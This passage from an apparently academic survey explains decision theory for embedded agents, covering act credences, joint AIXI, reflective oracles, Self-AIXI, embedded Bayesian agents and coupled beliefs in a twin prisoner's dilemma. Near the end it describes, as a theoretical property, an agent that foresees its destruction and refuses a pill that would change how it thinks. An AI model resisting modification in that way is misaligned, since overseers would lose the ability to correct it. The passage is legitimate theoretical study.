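Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. Ramsey and Joyce agree that when Nora makes up her mind, she enters a state that is about taking the umbrella, can be stronger or weaker, and leads her to take it. Joyce counts this state as partly a belief, so he thinks deliberation consists in forming beliefs about what one will do. Ramsey counts it as an intention, which then gives Nora evidence for the belief that she will take the umbrella.

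Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective shows why someone might resist calling an intention a belief. An intention is like the shopper's list, which his basket has to match, while most beliefs are like the detective's record, which has to match the basket. The state Joyce describes resembles both, because it brings about the act and accurately represents what the agent will do. Whether to call it a belief depends on whether one thinks beliefs must always fit evidence that existed before them.

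Once the terms are settled, Liu and Price say, both sides accept that an agent learns what she will do by deciding, not by gathering evidence about herself. They explain this by what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather, not at your own mind. Likewise, if someone asks what you are going to do, you consider what would be best to do.

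They give the example of a guest whose landlady asks him each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His first answer commits him to paying for the toast, while his second is only a forecast. His forecasts are usually wrong, so she sarcastically asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to have it today. The second question is odd because he can apparently answer it only by answering the first again.

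This does not remove the whole disagreement. Joyce says that a deliberating agent *need not* follow the earlier evidence about her choice, but she may. Liu and Price think this is too weak, because by deliberating she stops treating the matter as a question of evidence. So they still disagree about whether Nora can be making a forecast when she thinks "I'll probably take it, I usually do" while still deciding whether to take her umbrella. People seem to have thoughts like this quite often.

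Liu and Price acknowledge that an agent's construction can affect whether it can have credences about its own choices. They describe two imaginary machines that move left or right according to the toss of a coin. Partial Dice Head has a coin inside it and can consider evidence about the toss while the coin is in the air. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that, and cannot consider anything until the processor is back in place. Only Total Dice Head must go without a credence about its next move. If people can't decide and forecast at the same moment, they resemble Total Dice Head, but that limit would come from how people are built and need not apply to other agents.

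An assistant program on the guest's phone that knew his history could also keep an up-to-date probability that he will order toast, even while he hesitates. Liu and Price reply that the phone is not part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for his decision, though they allow that someone with a looser idea of agency could count the guest and his phone as one agent. Rabinowicz considers a similar division inside one mind, with one module that forms credences and another that makes choices. The thesis might then mean only that the choosing module has no access to certain forecasts the person has made.

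### Whether act credences have any use in choosing

Spohn also gave a simpler argument that does not mention bets. A person chooses the act she likes best, regardless of how probable it is, so her credences about her own acts make no difference to her choice and there is no reason to attribute them to her.

Rabinowicz replies that a harmless credence can exist without having a use. Nora had a credence about her umbrella last night, and she has learned nothing since then that would make her give it up. He also suggests that such credences have a modest use, since people can save time by not thinking hard about unattractive options they are very unlikely to choose.

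A stronger reply comes from Death in Damascus, a case in which a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the man will choose and will be waiting there. Such predictions are right nine times in ten. If the man's credence that he will go to Damascus is p, his credence that Death will be there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. When he is 75 per cent confident that he will go to Damascus, he is 70 per cent confident that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks safer. But once he thinks he will probably go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer. The two cities look equally safe only when p is 1/2.

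Here the act credence is evidence about where Death will be, so it bears on what to do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms turned this process into a general theory. In it, an agent calculates the expected value of each option, becomes more confident that she will take the options that look better than average, and repeats the calculation with her new credences. Hájek reports that Skyrms used the theory to derive several of game theory's equilibrium concepts from expected utility maximisation. In Frank Arntzenius's later version, deliberation ends when the credences stop changing, which for the traveller happens at 1/2.

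Levi would not accept such a case as evidence. He says that if deliberation crowds out prediction, then Newcomb's problem, which also involves a reliable predictor, is not a proper decision problem. His position is consistent, but someone facing a good predictor still has to act.

Joyce holds that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. The traveller does not reason that way, because he treats his likely choice only as evidence of Death's plans. An agent's credences about its own acts can therefore properly affect its choice through what they indicate about the rest of the world, even if the probability of an act is never itself a reason to do it.

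### What a naturalised account must deny

A naturalised account treats the agent's reasoning as a process in the world the agent forecasts, so it must allow that the agent can have credences about its own choices. A forecast of what the agent will do can be a state of its brain or memory like any other, and Partial Dice Head shows that a machine can have such a forecast while it decides.

The account must also deny that act credences are always irrational. An agent could try to avoid having them by storing only forecasts of what will happen if it takes each option, and working out the rest after it has chosen. AIXI does this, and it often works well enough. But during every decision, such an agent would have no overall credence about anything its choice might affect, which may be a large part of the future for an agent inside the world. It would also have to ignore what it knew about how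 machines like it behave, although an observer with the same information could use it. The account can still agree that some act credences are irrational, such as one that ignores a reliable record when the agent has no particular reason to depart from it.

A naturalised account can accept that the probability of an act is not a reason to perform it, but it cannot exclude act credences from deliberation altogether. An agent may have to deal with others who have predicted its choice, or with copies that will choose as it does. If Nora has a twin who always makes the same choice about umbrellas as she does, her credence that her twin will take one today has to equal her credence that she will take hers.

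## Predictors that include their own actions

When Nora notices that she is taking her umbrella, she also learns what her twin is doing. AIXI could not reason this way, because it has no credences about its own actions and so cannot treat them as evidence about anything else. Several variants of AIXI do predict their own actions. Their designers have had to work out whether such an agent can still learn about its surroundings, and what it should do when its own choice is evidence about someone else's.

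### Joint AIXI

The most direct change is to remove the double bar from AIXI's notation. Actions and percepts then form a single string, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, and Solomonoff's universal distribution M gives probabilities for all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. If h is the history so far, its credence that action a will bring percept e is

M(e | h a) = M(h a e) / M(h a)

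The agent then plans with these probabilities as AIXI plans with its own mixture. People had usually assumed this version would fail, but as far as Wyeth and Hutter know, nobody had analysed it in detail.

Dividing by M(h a) turns the action into evidence. Suppose a machine wakes up in one of two factories and considers each equally likely. In factory A, machines press a certain button 99 per cent of the time, and a green light comes on in 90 per cent of rounds. In factory B, machines press the button 1 per cent of the time, and the light comes on in 10 per cent of rounds. Nothing connects the button to the light. If the machine presses the button, its credence that it is in factory A rises to 0.99, and its credence that the light will come on is

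0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892

If it does not press, the figure is 0.108. An agent like AIXI, which learns only from percepts, would have a credence of 0.5 in both cases. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose the act that it would be best to learn it had performed. (It counts only past and present actions as evidence, and ignores what its plans for later might indicate.)

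Learning from actions is risky when the agent has no correct hypothesis about how it chooses them. Suppose the machine is in factory B but presses the button every time, for reasons its hypotheses don't cover. In ten typical rounds the light stays off nine times and comes on once, which divides the odds on factory A by about 43 million. But the ten presses multiply the same odds by 99¹⁰, or about 90 billion billion. The machine therefore becomes more and more certain that it is in factory A, and keeps expecting the light to come on even though it rarely does.

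A universal predictor would recover from this particular mistake, because one of its hypotheses is that the machine always presses and the light usually stays off. But joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

### An environment that copies the action

Their test case is a very simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept that follows is the same digit. AIXI learns this whatever the actions are, because an environment that copies the action is one of its hypotheses.

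Joint AIXI can fail to learn that each percept repeats the action before it. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that there is an infinite string in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet the universal distribution's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. If we read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts, the theorem applies to joint AIXI. For some series of actions, which no program could generate, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct percepts shrinks to zero.

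*Normalising* the predictor's probabilities, which means dividing each percept's probability by the sum for all percepts, removes the failure. Suppose that after the action 1, the predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to the percept 1 and 0.001 to the percept 0. It assigns the remaining 0.399 to programs that print nothing more. Normalising raises the probability of the correct percept, 1, to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

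In the copying environment, therefore, the original predictor keeps assigning too much probability to no digit coming, rather than to the wrong digit. Each program that prints the action and then stops is ruled out when the percept arrives, but the adversary's next actions give weight to other programs of the same kind.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalising would also be enough for environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unclear how much the failure matters when the agent chooses its own actions. Joint AIXI's policy may never produce the adversary's actions, so the theorem does not show that the agent behaves badly in ordinary environments. The positive result does not establish how fast the agent learns. Learning from actions should sometimes improve prediction, and Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that each mixture does significantly worse than the other in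 some cases.

They mention a compromise that does. It splits each joint hypothesis into a rule for actions and a rule for percepts, then mixes the percept rules and changes their weights only when percepts arrive. Some percept rules treat actions as evidence, but they gain weight only if this helps them predict percepts. The compromise never falls behind AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's mixture by more than a fixed amount, so an adversary cannot make it fail forever in the copying environment.

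### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's difficulties begin because it lacks a grain of truth, so another remedy is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. Adding the agent by hand does not work. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each plays the best reply. If the first player adds the second's policy to her list, her own best reply may change. The second player must then add her new policy to his list, which may change his reply. They need a fixed point, which is a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs about its members.

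Reflective oracles make such a class possible. A machine can query a reflective oracle about whether the probability that some machine will print 1 on a given input is greater than q, even if that machine queries the same oracle. This does not lead to contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly q. For example, suppose a machine queries whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would make the probability 0 and a definite no would make it 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

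No credence was correct for the agent whose brain scanner controlled the lamp, because the scanner gave a definite result even when the agent's credence was exactly 1/2. If the scanner had tossed a fair coin then, a credence of 1/2 would have been correct.

A machine can work out another machine's probabilities to any desired precision by asking the oracle about different values of q. It can therefore compare the values of two actions in a world of such machines. If the actions tie, the oracle's random answer can decide between them, so the machine never has to determine whether they tie. Having to determine this was a large part of what made AIXI so hard to compute. A version of AIXI built this way is one of the machines it has hypotheses about. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a randomized program can approximate this agent better the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter consider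 this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, though the agent's unlimited computation leaves it unclear how it would think about improving itself.

If a machine might run forever without printing anything, the oracle can also divide the missing probability arbitrarily between 0 and 1. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which leaves that probability out. Their oracle answers questions only about the predictions of one universal predictor, whose hypotheses are machines that can query the oracle. However, all the agents that use it must share a prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts, so they can plan only approximately and for a limited number of steps.

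### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another, its *self-model*, about its own policy. AIXI plans by assuming that all its later actions will be the best ones, whereas Self-AIXI considers only its next action and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts.

Predicting its own actions can let an agent plan far ahead without long calculations. At first the agent looks one step ahead. As its self-model comes to reflect this, the agent begins to predict that its future self will also look one step ahead. Choosing well now, given that prediction, amounts to looking two steps ahead. The process can repeat without limit.

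Self-AIXI can also get stuck. Suppose a job pays $10 for work on two days in a row, and each day's work costs the agent $1. AIXI assumes that it will finish what it starts, so starting is worth −$1 + $9 = $8. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives only a 5 per cent chance that it would work on the second day, starting is worth −$1 + 0.05 × $9 = −$0.55, so it does not start. Had it started, it would have worked on the second day, because working would then have been worth $9 and stopping nothing. It never finds this out because it never starts, and its predictions about what it actually does are accurate.

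Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI under certain conditions. One is that its hypotheses about its own policy must include its actual policy, which is called having a grain of truth. They did not show that any suitable class of policies meets this condition, but reflective oracles provide one. Another condition, roughly, is that the self-model must not lead the agent to undervalue untried actions much more than the actions it expects to take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable hypothesis classes would meet this second condition. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for agents with a Solomonoff prior. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed an environment and chose a universal machine for measuring simplicity such that the agent never learns to act optimally given its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. An agent that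 plans further ahead as time passes avoids this problem.

Self-AIXI also learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. In Nora's place, it would get better at predicting its own umbrella habits without learning anything from them about its twin.

### Universes that contain the agent

The *embedded Bayesian agent* of Meulemans and colleagues has a single set of beliefs. Each of its hypotheses is a *universe*, a probability distribution over whole histories of actions and percepts, which describes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents there. In each round, the agent updates its credences in these universes when it acts and again when a percept arrives. Its mixture over universes, now written M, gives it both a self-model, M(a | h), and a model of its environment, M(e | h a).

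In the simplest version, the agent ignores the self-model when it chooses. It calculates what each action would lead it to expect and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. It therefore has credences about its own acts, which the crowding-out thesis rules out, but it never chooses an act because of that act's probability. To avoid dividing zero by zero, it must give every action a nonzero probability, and a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random guarantees this.

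If the agent has a grain of truth, its predictions about its percepts and its own actions converge to the true probabilities. The world need not be stable or repetitive, and it may contain other learning agents. The condition is unusual because an embedded agent's universe includes its own policy, which depends on its prior and its way of planning. Changing the prior therefore also changes the universe that the prior has to include, whereas an ordinary learner faces the same environment whatever prior it starts from. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that meets this condition.

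An agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are *coupled* when learning about either would change its beliefs about the other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent whose prior beliefs are not coupled behaves exactly like an ordinary agent, so any difference in behaviour between the two kinds of agent comes from coupling. They expect coupling to be common because agents may share an origin, as relatives or copies of a program do, or may have found the same solution to similar problems.

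### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin who is very much like it. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent considers four universes:

| What the agent does | What the twin does | Prior weight | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.45 | 3 |
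| Cooperates | Defects | 0.05 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.05 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.45 | 1 |

Each player is as likely to cooperate as to defect, but their actions match with probability 0.9. If the agent cooperates, the last two universes are ruled out and its credence that the twin cooperates rises to 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. In general, if m is the probability of a match, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth 5 − 4m, so the agent cooperates when m is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71.

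If the agent's beliefs are not coupled, its credence p that the twin will cooperate is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p for every value of p.

Coupling also affects prediction. The universe where both players cooperate has a prior weight of 0.45, which limits the agent's total loss there to log(1/0.45), or about 1.15 bits. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its twin would give that universe a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a limit of 2 bits. Meulemans and colleagues call this difference of 0.85 bits the *degree of functional similarity* between agent and environment. It is negative in the universes where the players act differently, because coupling raises the limit there from 2 bits to about 4.3. They prove that coupled beliefs never predict worse than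 separate ones when averaged over the agent's own prior. This result only helps an agent whose prior is roughly right about how often others resemble it.

They argue that a preference for simple hypotheses produces coupling without any special assumption. Describing two unrelated policies of 100 bits each takes about 200 bits, but describing one of them and adding that the other player has a copy takes little more than 100. They prove that Solomonoff's prior is coupled whichever universal machine is used to define it.

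An agent still should not start out confident that it faces a copy. A universe with two copies has much more weight than a universe with any particular pair of different players, but there are far more pairs of different players. If the instruction to copy takes ten bits, universes with copies together have only about a thousandth of the total weight.

Evidence can make up for such a low prior, as one of their examples shows. Two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the present round. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so cooperating gains 1 if the other player is a copy and loses 1 if not. An agent therefore cooperates once it is more than 50 per cent confident that it faces a copy. Suppose each starts with a credence of 0.001 that the other is a copy. Each also thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an unrelated player always defects. Otherwise, it thinks an unrelated player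 has an even chance of defecting in each round until the first cooperation.

Both players defect at first, and each identical move is evidence that they are copies. Their credence that they are copies is about 0.48 after ten rounds and about 0.63 after eleven, so both cooperate from the twelfth round on. But if they had thought that slightly more than one unrelated player in a thousand always defects, they would have defected forever, because no number of shared defections would have convinced them that they were copies.

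### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist thinks the agent is wrong to cooperate in the single round, because its action has no effect on its twin. Defecting earns the agent 2 more than cooperating if the twin cooperates, and 1 more if the twin defects. The agent's action may be a sign of what the twin does, but choosing an action because it is a good sign changes only what the agent believes. On this view, the agent should update its credences in universes when percepts arrive, not when it considers an action. With the weights in the table, the twin then cooperates with probability 1/2 whichever action the agent considers, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

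The objection is easier to see in the factory example. Suppose a green light is worth a dollar to the machine and pressing the button costs it ten cents. The evidential calculation values pressing at about 79 cents and not pressing at about 11, so the machine pays the ten cents even though the button does nothing.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that the machine would normally know what it was inclined to do before it acted. If it already expects to press, it learns little from pressing. Convergence strengthens this reply, since the self-model of an agent with a grain of truth comes to predict what the agent does. But the machine must also evaluate the act it does not expect, and it would still learn something from that act. An agent used to pressing could keep paying to press because a failure to press would suggest that it was in the other factory. Enough experience of the light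 would settle which factory it was in, but a twin makes a new choice each time, so the dispute about twins remains.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential approach. It allows forms of cooperation that causal agents cannot achieve, and it suits predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily separate what an action causes from what it indicates. Neither reason answers the objection. The second concerns what is easy to build. As for the first, two evidential twins who always match get 3 each while two causal twins get 1 each, but the causal theorist can agree that it is better to be in the first pair and still deny that either twin's choice puts it there.

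Behaviour alone may not show which theory an agent follows. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent that does not know what its actions cause, and give it the hypothesis that the other player's move is a copy of its own. In the repeated game, this agent can learn to cooperate, as the embedded agent does, but it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues think a high prior for that hypothesis would be harder to justify than a high prior for facing a copy.

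### Embedded equilibria

In game theory, a set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing policy while the others kept theirs. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues object to the assumption that the others would keep their policies, which may be false if the players reason alike.

Their *embedded equilibrium* replaces that clause with a shared distribution that specifies how the players' policies depend on one another. Each player uses it to infer what a departure from the equilibrium would indicate about the others. If it implies that twins always match, a twin who considers defecting expects a payoff of 1 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The idea draws on Spohn's "dependency equilibria". Spohn was an early critic of act credences who later defended a theory in which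 players' decisions can depend on each other.

In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each player has its own beliefs about such departures. The only requirements are that its policy is the best reply to those beliefs and that the beliefs are right about everything that actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective equilibrium when they play a game repeatedly and see each other's moves. If they all start from the same mixture of universes, their behaviour also comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

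The weak point is what each agent believes would follow an action it never takes. If both twins always cooperate, each can evaluate defection only with a credence about the other's move given an act that has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues obtain this credence as a limit, in which the agent gives a tiny probability ε to both players defecting and the rest to both cooperating, and ε then shrinks to zero. Defecting is worth 1 however small ε becomes, so cooperating is best. But if the agent had instead given ε to the case in which it defects alone, defecting would be worth 5 and cooperating would no longer be best. Both sets of beliefs predict mutual cooperation in the limit, so observing mutual cooperation cannot favour one over the other.

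This problem is most severe in more general settings, where agents may see only part of what happens and have to learn what their actions are worth. There, any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium for *some* beliefs, because each player may be convinced that any departure from its policy would be a disaster. The same holds for the subjective version of Nash equilibrium. We can therefore infer very little about how well agents do from their convergence to a subjective equilibrium in these settings, and Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need to explore enough to test such beliefs.

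### How much dualism remains

These agents no longer treat their own actions as inputs from outside the world, but they still have fixed input and output channels. Every universe produces alternating actions and percepts in a code chosen in advance, and the agent's predictions depend on that code. The theory does not specify which physical states the symbols correspond to. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, by contrast, the agent searches a physical description for its own program. The convergence theorems also cover only universes in which the agent's policy and its environment are two programs that exchange symbols, so the environment does not rewrite the policy.

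The agent can foresee its own destruction, for example by a falling anvil, because some of its hypotheses stop producing symbols. These hypotheses leave some probability unassigned to any next symbol, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest assigning it to the end of the universe, including the agent.

A pill that would change how the agent thinks is a harder case, and the result depends on how the agent plans. An agent that searches for the best policy has the same problem as AIXI, and it also treats its own sensible later actions as evidence that the pill had no effect. An agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on its self-model can predict that it would act foolishly after taking the pill, and so refuse it. This reliance on a self-model makes Self-AIXI give up on a two-day job, but it also lets an agent account for the possibility that something might change it.

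Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence goes much further. In its most extreme version, the computation that runs the world also runs the agent, and can alter or erase it like any other bits on the tape. Wyeth and Hutter have doubts about the model but grant that it seems to capture every problem of being embedded. However, the theorems about embedded Bayesian agents depend on the structure that Orseau and Ring removed. For example, M(e | h a) is undefined without a fixed place for actions.

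The other assumption that remains from the outside view is unlimited computation. An agent with a reflective oracle is no more powerful than the machines in its world, which is an advance on AIXI, but unlike Emmy, it is not smaller than its world. Meulemans and colleagues describe these agents as a possible "gold standard", an ideal that practical agents could approximate.

Meulemans and colleagues connect the theory to present-day AI systems. A large model trained to predict sequences that mix its own actions with observations has, in effect, a single model of both itself and its environment. Many AI agents are also instances of the same base model, so coupled beliefs would often be correct for them. Meulemans and colleagues criticise the usual training method, which uses the predictive model only as a starting point and then reinforces whatever has worked in the past. They propose that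 an agent use its predictions to prepare for a future in which other agents are also learning. However, the convergence theorems assume exact Bayesian updating and a grain of truth, and a trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy either assumption.
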